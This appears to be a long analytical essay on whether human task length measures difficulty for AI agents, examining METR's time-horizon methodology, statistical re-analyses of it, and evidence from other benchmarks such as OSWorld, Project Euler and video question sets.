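Goel is right that steady gains in the number of tasks solved will look exponential when the tasks are evenly spaced by the logarithm of human time. But the method doesn't guarantee steady gains. It also doesn't create the link between length and success, which Kwa and colleagues found in the models' average success rates before fitting a curve to any single system. If models had failed short and long tasks equally often, the fitted slopes would have been close to zero. Still, a smooth trend in horizons is weak evidence that length measures difficulty, because a suite with a much looser link between length and success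 could also produce one.

By 2026, the shortage was worse at the top of the range, where Time Horizon 1.1 has only five tasks of 16 hours or longer. If all five took 20 hours, a system with a slope of 0.5 should solve about two of them with a 12-hour horizon, between two and three with a 24-hour horizon, and just over three with a 48-hour horizon. Quadrupling the horizon adds only about one success, so evaluators can't reliably tell these systems apart. Running each task more times helps little, because a system often gets the same result on every run of a task.

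The shortage also makes confidence intervals lopsided, because few tasks are hard enough to rule out a much longer horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's upper limit is 5.5 times its estimated horizon, while the estimate is 2.4 times the lower limit.

Adding more long tasks narrows the intervals. METR reports that the upper limit of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate when the newer suite added more tasks of eight hours or longer. But the number of these tasks with measured human times fell from six to five, so the gain in precision came mostly from tasks whose lengths METR had estimated.

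The intervals leave out some of this uncertainty. ErnestScribbler found that they widen by 14% when the analysis allows for error in the human times. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3.

On tasks of more than a day, AI success might keep falling with each doubling of human time, or it might level off. METR's five tasks in this range are too few to show which, especially if some of their lengths are wrong.

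### Longer tasks in the November 2026 update

METR had trouble finding harder tasks because AI agents could already do some very long ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member wrote in early 2026 that agents had completed some very well-specified software projects that would take a person weeks or months, including writing a web browser, writing a C compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run) and porting a large game. The results had faults, but they were better than the agents' measured horizons would suggest. The writer doubted that METR's evaluators could create enough similar but harder tasks to measure the best agents through the end of 2026.

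The projects are exceptions to the rule that longer tasks are harder. A compiler takes a long time to write, but its purpose is clear, and an agent can test it on programs whose correct output is known. The projects suggest that agents can complete work that would take humans months when the goal is exact and progress is easy to check. But because people choose which successes to publicise, we can't infer from them how often agents would succeed on other long projects.

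METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks. In it, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reported that METR found some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

In METR's original study, Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America says the original chart showed them doubling every four months, which is closer to the 131 days that METR later estimated for systems released since 2023, using the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks.

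Continued exponential progress means that newer systems can do longer tasks than older ones could, but it doesn't establish how steeply success falls with length among the new tasks. A system could improve quickly on both two-day and two-week projects even if they are almost equally hard for it. To learn whether length still predicts difficulty at that scale, evaluators need to compare one system's success rates on tasks of different lengths, using sound estimates of human time.

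### Why the agents failed

Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a model released a year later, and sorted them by cause.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

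GPT-4 most often failed by repeating something that didn't work. o1 rarely did so, but half of its failures came from stopping too early. Both problems fit METR's view that agents struggle more with carrying a task through to the end than with the skills each step requires. Reasoning errors, about a fifth of each model's failures, fit this view less well, because a single hard inference can make an agent fail even a task with few steps.

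The counts don't show that o1 gave up more often than GPT-4 on the same tasks. The sample is small, and o1 solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. Both models are old by 2026 standards, and later ones may fail for different reasons.

Kwa and colleagues also noticed that agents had particular trouble when they got no clear feedback on whether their actions were working, or when they had to look for information nobody had pointed them to. A task of any length can have either feature. METR scored its tasks for messiness to test whether features like these matter.

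### Messiness at equal length

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues list five differences:

- A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be.
- No task requires the agent to cooperate or compete with other autonomous agents.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake, as chess does when one blunder loses a game.
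- The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

They turned these and other differences into 16 messiness factors, including how novel a task is, and scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on them. After controlling for human time, they found that the models did worse on messier tasks. Human time therefore doesn't fully explain how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems, even within software.

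They also split the tasks into a messier and a tidier group and tracked AI systems' progress on each. Success rates were lower in the messier group but rose at a similar pace, with no sign of levelling off.

METR's human times leave out failed attempts, which could bias this comparison. If people fail messy tasks more often than tidy ones, the times for messy tasks will be too short. A messy task rated at four hours may then take people longer than a tidy one with the same rating, and some of the apparent effect of messiness could come from extra length that METR didn't measure.

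The tasks are also all relatively tidy. A program scores every task and none involves other agents, so METR's data can't show how much harder tasks become without automatic scoring or with other agents involved. Witkin uses METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work to argue that the tasks are too unrealistic to be much use for judging how AI systems affect real jobs. The similar progress on METR's messier tasks partly answers his objection, but only for the kinds of messiness in the suite.

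Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), points out that evaluators need tasks they can mark mechanically as a success or failure, so they choose clear-cut work and leave out the rest. That would make the link between length and success look stronger than it is in ordinary software work. When every task has a clear goal and an automatic score, tasks differ less in the other ways that make work hard, so length accounts for more of the remaining variation.

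METR similarly warns on its page of current results that its tasks are much cleaner than economically valuable work, which tends to involve other people and goals that a program can't score. Lee adds that workers sometimes don't know which task needs doing, that goals change during a project, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good.

### Tasks that need judgment

In the November 2026 update, AI systems did badly at designing evaluations and grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR found them weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

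The grading result is the better evidence that judgment is a separate source of difficulty, because it includes a comparison with people. It's also hard to attribute the result to length, since grading one argument needn't take long. The evaluation-design result is harder to interpret because we don't know how many evaluations METR's staff would have found useful if people had designed them in similar conditions. People also find it difficult to design good evaluations, and METR itself had trouble making harder tests for the latest systems.

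Newsroom America offers an explanation based on how developers train AI systems. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, has produced much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. It works well there because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

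If this explanation is right, how hard a task is for AI depends partly on how easily developers can check answers to that type of task during training. A month-long programming project with thorough tests could then be easier for an AI system than an hour of work whose quality only an expert can judge. The compiler and browser projects are consistent with this, but neither they nor the November tasks are a direct test of the explanation, because the tasks differ in subject and required knowledge as well as in how easy they are to check.

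Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests. He told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that researchers need to do much more work to fully understand them.

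## Statistical re-analyses: is twice the time always the same step in difficulty?

METR's fitted curve treats every doubling of human time as the same step in difficulty for an AI system. This is roughly right over the whole range of METR's tasks, but it fails for tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes, where AI systems do nearly as well on the longer tasks as on the shorter ones. Reasonable alternatives to METR's statistical model also shorten recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

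### How item response theory works

A student's exam score depends partly on which questions were in the exam. Someone who gets 60% on a hard exam may be better at mathematics than someone who gets 80% on an easy one. IRT separates the student from the exam by giving each student an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, they combine like this:

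log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

A student whose ability is 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty.

Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so a computer searches for the values that make the recorded right and wrong answers most probable. Questions that even strong students miss get high difficulties, and students who answer them correctly get high abilities. The zero point is arbitrary, since adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged.

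Questions also differ in how well they separate strong students from weak ones. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, contrasts "What is 3×2?", which everybody gets right, with a simple proof, which strong students can write and weak ones can't. The two-parameter model therefore gives each question a discrimination as well:

log-odds of a correct answer = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

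METR's formula has the same structure if we write it as slope × (log₂(time horizon) − log₂(human time)). The AI system takes the student's place, its ability is the logarithm of its time horizon, and a task's difficulty is the logarithm of human time. METR assumes these difficulties rather than estimating them from the results, so going from one minute to two counts as the same step in difficulty as going from eight hours to 16. METR also gives each AI system its own slope, while the two-parameter model would give each task its own.

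### Four models of the same results

Nguyen and Fithian checked that assumption by fitting four statistical models to the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. In the first model, which is METR's, each system has its own horizon and slope.

The second model gives all the systems one shared slope. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had already tried this in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). He left out one task family at a time and predicted each system's results on it from the rest. The predictions improved as he moved the systems' slopes towards their average, and were best when all the slopes were equal. A slope estimated from one system's results is apparently so noisy that the average predicts better. The difference between Claude Opus 4.5's slope of 0.41 and GPT-5's slope of 0.57 may therefore be mostly chance.

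Nguyen and Fithian's third model, which they call Model 1, drops the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time:

log-odds of success = ability − slope × f(log₂(human time))

Here f is a smooth curve that can rise steeply, gently or hardly at all, but can never fall. All 26 systems share the same f, so every system's results help determine its shape. METR had also tried flexible curves, but it fitted a separate one to each system, and these predicted no better than straight lines.

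Their full model, Model 2, gives each task its own hidden difficulty:

difficulty = f(log₂(human time)) + family effect + task effect

The two effects are random deviations that average zero. One allows a whole family of tasks to be harder or easier than the tasks' lengths suggest, and the other allows the same for a single task. The spread of both deviations can change with task length. Model 2 estimates how similar the tasks in a family are, so it doesn't need METR's rule for giving large families less weight.

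Model 2 also allows for repeated runs that give the same result. If METR's curve gave the true chance of success on every task, and each run were an independent draw, about 60% of the sets of runs by one system on one task would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Such agreement should be rare when success is uncertain, since eight independent runs with a 50% chance of success would all agree less than 1% of the time.

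The hidden difficulties account for the part of the gap that arises because some tasks are easy or hard for every system. Another part arises because a particular system is good or bad at a particular task, so Model 2 includes a correlation between that system's runs on the task. Repeated runs then add less information. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, eight runs would carry about as much information as two independent ones.

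### The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian found that f is nearly flat from two to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A system therefore improves much less when its horizon grows from three to 30 minutes than when it grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold.

In the flat stretch, where success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, a small improvement can lengthen the horizon a lot. Suppose a system solves 50% of two-minute tasks and 40% of 30-minute tasks, so its 50% horizon is two minutes. If its log-odds of success then rise by 0.4 on every task, it will solve 60% of the two-minute tasks and 50% of the 30-minute ones, and its horizon will be 30 minutes. Where log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the same improvement would lengthen the horizon by a factor of only 1.6.

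The change from METR's single-step SWAA tasks to its HCAST tasks can't directly explain the flat stretch, because the change happens at about one minute and all the tasks between two and 30 minutes come from HCAST. Errors in the human times would be a good explanation only if they were worse in this range than elsewhere, because errors at every length would flatten the whole curve.

One plausible cause is that, in short tasks, baseliners spent a large share of their time on the instructions. A 15-minute task may therefore have longer instructions than a five-minute task but be no harder for an AI system, which reads quickly. Nguyen and Fithian don't test this or any other cause.

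The correction matters most for six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the straight line and both new models give nearly the same success curves, so the flat stretch affects estimates of past AI progress more than estimates for current systems.

### How much better the new models predict

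A flexible curve always fits the data it was built from at least as well as a straight line does, so Nguyen and Fithian tested each model on tasks they hadn't used to fit it. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four, and scored its predictions for the fifth.

Nguyen and Fithian used four scores. The Brier score is the squared gap between the predicted chance and the result, so a prediction of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the system succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The other two scores test the 50% and 80% horizons directly, by counting failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. For the 80% horizon, a failure on a shorter task counts four times as much as a success on a longer one. They calculated each score with three weightings: one counts every task equally, one counts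 every family equally, and one falls between the two.

This gave 12 comparisons, and both new models had better average scores than the shared-slope model on all of them. The shared-slope model was a strong baseline, because it had beaten METR's original method on 11 of the 12.

The 12 results are not independent, because they all come from the same runs on the same families, and the Brier score is itself an average of threshold scores like the ones for the horizons. Nguyen and Fithian also compared the models separately for each AI system, and most of those differences were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The evidence for the new models comes from pooling the systems, and much of the gain is in systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes. The flat stretch carries over to families that the models hadn't seen, but every family comes from METR's suite, so another benchmark might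 not have it.

### Why ability scores reproduce METR's plot

Nguyen and Fithian's horizons differ from METR's even though the abilities in Model 2 match METR's. Nguyen and Fithian converted each system's ability to minutes with the formula 2^(u + v × ability), choosing the constants u and v to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The resulting plot was almost identical to METR's (R² = 0.996).

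To get a horizon from Model 2, one finds the human time at which f equals the system's ability divided by the slope. This last step stretches the horizons in the flat region. METR's method has no such step because it assumes f is a straight line. A straight line gives nearly the same abilities because each system's ability depends on its results on every task, and the flat region covers only part of the range.

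Some agreement was inevitable, because any two measures that rise steadily with AI progress will correlate. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, reports that Epoch's index has a correlation of about 0.97 (an R² of about 0.94) with a plain ranking of the same AI systems. An R² of 0.996 is still impressive by comparison.

METR's horizons depend mostly on a system's overall success rate, as *How to game the METR plot* argued. In the Rasch model, too, the total number of successes determines a system's estimated ability when every system attempts the same tasks. Lewis finds that the logarithm of METR's horizon rises almost linearly with the share of tasks solved, and that each extra 6% of tasks solved doubles the horizon.

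Nguyen and Fithian conclude that METR may have been measuring ability and labelling it in minutes. The trend in the plot is still a real trend in ability, but the label "four minutes" doesn't reliably give the length of task that a system solves half the time, at least in the flat stretch.

### Tests of predictiveness and comparability

Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for measuring capability in units of task length:

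1. The tasks represent the real work that people care about.
2. One ability per system and one difficulty per task are enough to describe the results.
3. Human time means the same thing on every task, and evaluators measure it well.
4. Human time predicts AI difficulty (predictiveness).
5. A given ratio of human times means the same change in difficulty at every length (comparability).

They assume the first three and test only the last two. The third is a large assumption for a suite in which many human times are estimates. The second is also open to doubt. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post that adds human results to an index like Epoch's, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI systems. No single ranking of difficulty can fit both groups, so the post uses four kinds of skill.

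Comparing a system with a three-minute horizon to one with a 30-minute horizon tests whether human time predicts AI difficulty in that range. If it does, the second system should do much better than the first on both three-minute and 30-minute tasks. If the second system does only slightly better on both, the tenfold difference in horizon is misleading.

Testing comparability requires two pairs of systems whose horizons differ by the same factor. If one pair has horizons of three and 30 minutes, and the other has horizons of 30 minutes and five hours, the gap in success rates should be about the same in both pairs. A measure can pass the first test and fail this one, for example if difficulty always rises with task length but rises much faster for long tasks.

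Nguyen and Fithian propose two graphs for checking these conditions. The first plots each task's estimated AI difficulty against its human time, along with f. A reference line rises 0.71 standard deviations in difficulty for each standard deviation in log human time, the slope at which length would account for half the variation in difficulty. By this standard, human time predicts difficulty well across METR's whole suite but poorly between two and 30 minutes. The graph also shows that comparability fails, because f is much steeper on either side of that range.

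The second graph shows how the chance of success has changed with each new AI system, with separate lines for tasks of 15 seconds, one minute, four minutes, 15 minutes, one hour, four hours and 16 hours. Widely spaced lines mean that length predicts success well. The lines for four-minute and 15-minute tasks almost merge. METR's formula cannot show this, because it makes the spacing depend only on the ratio between the lengths.

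Human time can fail the predictiveness test across a whole benchmark, as METR found with questions about videos. Even in software, f could flatten again or steepen beyond METR's longest tasks, and a straight-line model wouldn't show the change.

### How much tasks of equal length differ

Even if average difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, length can be a poor guide to the difficulty of a single task. Moss measured the scatter with another IRT model of METR's data, which assumes this straight line but lets each task deviate from it. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI systems as a typical task 4.7 times as long. For a task two standard deviations harder, the factor was about 23.

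If the deviations follow a bell curve, a task that takes people twice as long as another is harder for AI systems about 62% of the time, and one that takes eight times as long is harder about 83%. These figures nearly match the earlier ones based on average success rates, although Moss used a different method and a later version of the suite.

Some of the scatter comes from errors in measuring or estimating how long tasks take humans. Barry estimates that 80% of individual baselines are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. By a rough calculation, errors of this size would account for nearly half of Moss's variance on tasks with estimated times, but less than a tenth on tasks with three successful baselines. Most of the scatter on the baselined tasks must therefore have other causes, such as differences in the knowledge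 or feedback the tasks involve.

The scatter also affects what an 80% horizon means. Moss distinguishes a "typical" horizon, based on a task of average difficulty for its length, from a "marginal" one, based on a random task of that length. If a system solves every task no harder than a typical one-hour task and fails every harder one, its typical 80% horizon is one hour. But with Moss's scatter, one in five 16-minute tasks is harder than a typical one-hour task, so the system's marginal 80% horizon is 16 minutes.

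The imaginary system has no randomness, yet its 50% horizon is nearly four times its marginal 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of four to six in real systems. Variation between tasks of equal length could therefore be the main reason METR's curves slope so gently.

Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes by the typical definition and less than one minute by the marginal definition. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Moss first described it as typical, but METR researchers replied that it is closer to marginal because METR fits its curve to every task at each length, easy or hard. Moss accepted that the description was wrong.

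A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got marginal 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because Moss had treated errors in the estimated times as real differences in difficulty. Until researchers can separate these errors from real differences, an 80% horizon could be wrong by a large factor.

### How the choice of curve changes the horizons

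Barry tried 11 alternatives to METR's standard curve. For recent systems, reasonable choices lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

The main cause is a handful of failures on very easy tasks. METR's curve can predict a 99.9% chance of success on a task that takes a few seconds. If the system fails anyway, the fitting method assigns a very large penalty, which it can reduce only by flattening the whole curve. A flatter curve lowers the 80% horizon and, for the strongest systems, raises the 50% horizon, because the suite has too few long tasks to constrain that end of the curve.

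Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed record was better than the real one. Lewis suggests that the SWAA tasks separate strong systems from weak ones less sharply than the HCAST tasks do. If so, a single slope for both is a compromise, and removing the failures on short tasks lets the curve follow the steeper HCAST results.

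A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect. Until March 2026, the software included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. Fixing the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

Errors in the recorded human times also inflate the longest horizons. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose times are too high, just as the top scorers in an exam probably include some lucky guessers. Barry estimated this effect by adding artificial errors to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating backwards to a suite with no errors. He warns that the result is very uncertain. For the strongest systems, he could not rule out that correcting the errors would shorten the horizon by anything from zero to 60%.

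The table shows how these choices affect the results for Claude Opus 4.6, METR's highest-scoring system at the time. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes Barry gives.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's method | 12 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes |
| One slope shared by all systems | about 8 hours 20 minutes | about 1 hour 35 minutes |
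| METR's method, unpublished tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | about 50 minutes |
| METR's method, corrected for errors in human time | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| Shared slope, corrected for errors in human time | 7 hours 51 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |

All the 50% horizons are within METR's published range of 5 to 66 hours. After the correction for errors, the two methods nearly agree, which suggests that much of their original disagreement came from how errors in the human times affected each method.

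The third row has a different explanation. A few tasks of one kind added hours to Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. The model did much better than its predecessor on four published RE-Bench problems, each rated at eight hours of human time, and on one of them the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on the published tasks, and the model is generally strong at optimisation problems like these.

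Barry considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Forecasts would still be uncertain even if task lengths were measured perfectly. Moss fitted four shapes of progress over time, including one that levels off and two that can accelerate, and all four matched the results from METR's newer suite about equally well.

### Whether capability has a natural scale

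Nguyen and Fithian can call one step in difficulty larger than another only if they have a scale on which equal distances mean equal amounts. The Celsius scale works this way, since the difference between 10 and 20 degrees is the same as between 20 and 30. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale. Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, had made a related complaint about people who look for speed-ups and turning points in graphs of benchmark scores.

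Lewis objects that in IRT the assumed curve determines the distances between capability levels. On the standard S-shaped curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark is one unit of capability and going from 50% to 88% is two. A different curve would give different units, and the results may not show which curve is right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind Epoch's index, compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at the top and bottom. According to Lewis, the two fitted almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868.

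The Rasch model avoids part of the problem by assuming that all tasks have the same discrimination. One more unit of ability then adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every task, so ability has a consistent unit. Nguyen and Fithian's models share this property because they use a single slope throughout. But Lewis points out that the unit measures success on the benchmark's tasks, and that nothing determines how such success relates to capability in general.

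Lewis also argues that measuring capability in plain minutes leads to absurd conclusions. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's at 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, AI would have improved more between these two releases than in its entire history before them. Lewis thinks the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, and that less able people take longer by a constant factor. If so, it makes more sense to treat equal ratios of time as equal steps, as METR's logarithmic scale does.

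The flat stretch shows that a rule of this kind may hold for people but not for AI systems. In METR's comparison of maintainers with contractors, the ratio between their times varied widely, which is also evidence against a constant multiple.

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Lewis's essay replies that independent measures agree. Epoch's index and METR's horizons have a correlation of 0.85. Lewis answers that this supports the measures' ranking of AI systems but is little evidence about the distances between them. Another commenter objects that temperature had no obvious scale at first either. Thermometers based on different physical effects disagree between the points where they are calibrated to match, and scientists settled on a scale by building models and checking how well those models predicted what people needed to know.

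Nguyen and Fithian's second graph is the best reply because it doesn't require a scale of capability. It shows each system's chance of success on tasks of a given length, so someone choosing between two systems for a four-hour task can compare their chances without knowing how much more capable one is than the other.

Their main finding also holds up against Lewis's objection. If AI systems succeed about equally often on two-minute and 30-minute tasks, those tasks are about equally hard for them on any scale that ranks difficulty by success. The claim that difficulty rises in a nearly straight line elsewhere is less secure, because the line could bend if success rates were converted into difficulty using a different curve.

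## Tests in other domains: where length predicts difficulty and where it does not

Outside METR's software tasks, the relationship between task length and AI difficulty ranges from very steep on programming-contest problems to almost absent on questions about videos. In everyday and professional computer work, longer tasks are harder for AI agents on average, but many short ones are hard too. Most of these benchmarks have worse data on human completion times than METR's suite, and some researchers guessed the times from how hard the tasks looked.

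### METR's rule for a usable link

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) covers nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many AI systems and some estimate of how long the tasks take humans. METR fitted the same S-shaped curve as in its original study, adjusting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

A time horizon means little if success hardly depends on task length, so METR excluded from its main analysis any benchmark on which more than half of the AI systems tested had a slope below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, the odds of failure are multiplied by 1.28 each time the human completion time doubles. A system that solved half of a benchmark's 15-minute tasks would solve 38% of its one-hour tasks, compared with 23% at the slope of about 0.6 that METR found on its own suite.

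METR could apply this rule only where it had results for individual tasks or for groups of tasks sorted by difficulty. Many benchmarks publish only one overall score per system, which isn't enough to calculate a slope. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and estimated the horizon that would produce the score. It lacked task-level results for MATH (competition mathematics), RLBench (robot manipulation), and OSWorld and WebArena (computer and web use), and named these as the first benchmarks on which to test the link between length and difficulty.

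METR also assumed that longer tasks are harder when it calculated its figures for Tesla's driver-assistance software. It counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task and assumed that failures occur at a constant rate, which makes longer drives harder by definition.

### Contest problems and science questions

LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, had a much steeper slope than METR's own suite. Thomas Kwa estimated typical times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes for its three difficulty levels, based on how long similar problems took him when he was preparing for job interviews. METR calculated that the two slopes would match if hard problems took about 40 times as long as easy ones, instead of five times. That implies a slope of roughly 1.4 on LiveCodeBench.

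METR suspects that the hard problems are harder for reasons besides length. If so, the steep slope shows that length rises with some other source of difficulty, not that length matters more in contests than in ordinary programming.

Nobody timed people on METR's version of the AIME, a 15-question, three-hour mathematics exam for strong school students. Kwa, who had taken the exam four times, assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives about five minutes for the first question and 24 for the last. To account for failed attempts, he assumed that a good contestant has a 98% chance of solving the first question and a 10% chance of solving the last. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the human time for the last question becomes about four hours.

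The slope was similar for weak and strong AI systems. But Kwa derived the times from the order of the questions, which already reflects how hard they are for people. The result shows that questions people find hard are also hard for AI, but gives little independent evidence about time.

Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, records how long people take to solve them. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) took the five fastest correct submissions for each of 50 problems and used their geometric mean as the human time. Across 3,840 AI attempts, failures became more common as human time rose. When they grouped the problems by human time, a simple curve accounted for a median of 92% of the variation between groups. Grouping averages out the differences between problems with similar human times, so human time would predict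 success on a single problem less well.

Project Euler measures solve times from when a problem is published, even if a solver starts later. Holmes and Schmitt used only the fastest solvers' times because those solvers had probably started immediately. Since these people are exceptionally quick, their times are probably shorter than a wider group of strong solvers would need.

Holmes and Schmitt also measured how much text the AI systems generated for each correct answer. As problems got harder, this amount grew more slowly than human effort for 20 of 25 system configurations, contrary to the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that AI effort would grow faster. With GPT-5.4, for example, a problem that took people twice as long required about 1.6 times as much text. The analysis leaves out problems that a system failed more than half the time, so it misses those where AI search may break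 down.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, length is measured as human time, averaged from two experts' annotations. METR found that length seemed to matter a good deal for GPT-4 Turbo but little for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions correctly. When a system makes few mistakes, some may come from errors in the answer key, which needn't be more common on long questions. METR raised this possibility for another strong system, o3-mini, but didn't test it. The slopes relating length to performance are also noisy because there are few questions and their times span a narrow range.

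### Video length and other substitutes for human time

Video-MME, which tests systems with questions about videos, failed METR's rule. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If a typical video lasts one minute in the first group and 45 minutes in the second, those scores give a slope of about 0.14. METR estimated that the model's success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

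Other video benchmarks gave similar results. Length barely affected success on LVBench. On LongVideoBench, GPT-4o's score dropped by only 10% between the shortest and longest groups, and systems usually did worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds.

METR had no human times for these questions, so it used video length, a poor substitute because someone with a playback bar can skip most of an hour-long video. METR therefore used CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video needed to answer the question. It ran GPT-4o-mini on all 3,000 questions and compared its success rate with the length of those parts rather than the whole video. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling in length, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. In METR's original software study, the average model's success rate fell by seven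 points per doubling.

Irrelevant footage therefore can't be the whole explanation. METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't add steps to the task. A question may depend on two or three moments whether the video lasts five minutes or an hour, and the question usually isn't longer either. METR's definition of a task excludes searching a huge text for a few scattered facts, and most long-video questions are the same kind of search. The video results are evidence against using the length of the material as a measure of difficulty. Human time might still predict AI success on these questions, but METR couldn't find data to check this.

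Price was also a poor substitute for task length. SWE-Lancer consists of priced freelance programming jobs, and o1's success on them did not correlate significantly with price. METR found this surprising because the work resembles that in other software benchmarks where length does predict success.

The number of necessary actions seems to predict difficulty better. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight AI models on 120 interactive tasks from six families and measured each task's length by the number of actions in the best available solution. It compared tasks only within the same family, which largely removes differences between kinds of task. Success was 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks than on the shortest (95% confidence interval: 29 to 58 points). The paper warns that this association doesn't prove that length causes failure, since longer tasks within a family may also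 be harder in other ways.

### Computer use

Computer use provided the clearest sign that tasks that take humans the same time can differ in difficulty for AI across domains. In METR's 2025 study, time horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. One cause was poor mouse control, which contributed to more than 75% of the 550 failures that OSWorld's creators examined. But systems also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying structure as text, so poor mouse control can't explain the whole gap.

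Those scores are now out of date, as leading agents completed about 80% of the original OSWorld tasks by mid-2026. Those tasks take people a median of two minutes. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced 108 longer tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file a travel expense claim by reading the policy, finding receipts in an email inbox, checking them against bank records and copying personal details from an earlier claim.

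Two annotators timed each task but recorded only a range, such as "10–30 min" or "2–5 hours". XLANG Lab took the midpoint of each range and then the geometric mean of the two midpoints. It called a task hard for agents if five AI models averaged less than 30% of the available points. Of the tasks under 30 minutes, 44.4% were hard, compared with 57.4% of those between 30 minutes and two hours and 76.3% of those over two hours.

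The models also completed fewer of the longer tasks. The last column below combines the four models' results.

| Human time | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20% | 24% | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% | 14% | 10% | 15% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% | 8% | 4% | 11% |
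| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The completion rate hardly changes for tasks of up to 90 minutes, then falls quickly. If tasks in the first group typically take 30 minutes and those in the third take 110, METR's usual slope of 0.6 would predict a drop from 16% to about 6%, rather than to the observed 11%. But each cell covers only 17 to 25 tasks, so one more success would raise a model's rate by four to six percentage points.

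XLANG Lab stopped every attempt after 500 steps, which could have made long tasks look harder than they were. The limit affected Claude Opus 4.7 on 24% of tasks but GPT-5.5 on only one. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell just as far, so the limit is unlikely to be the main reason for the decline.

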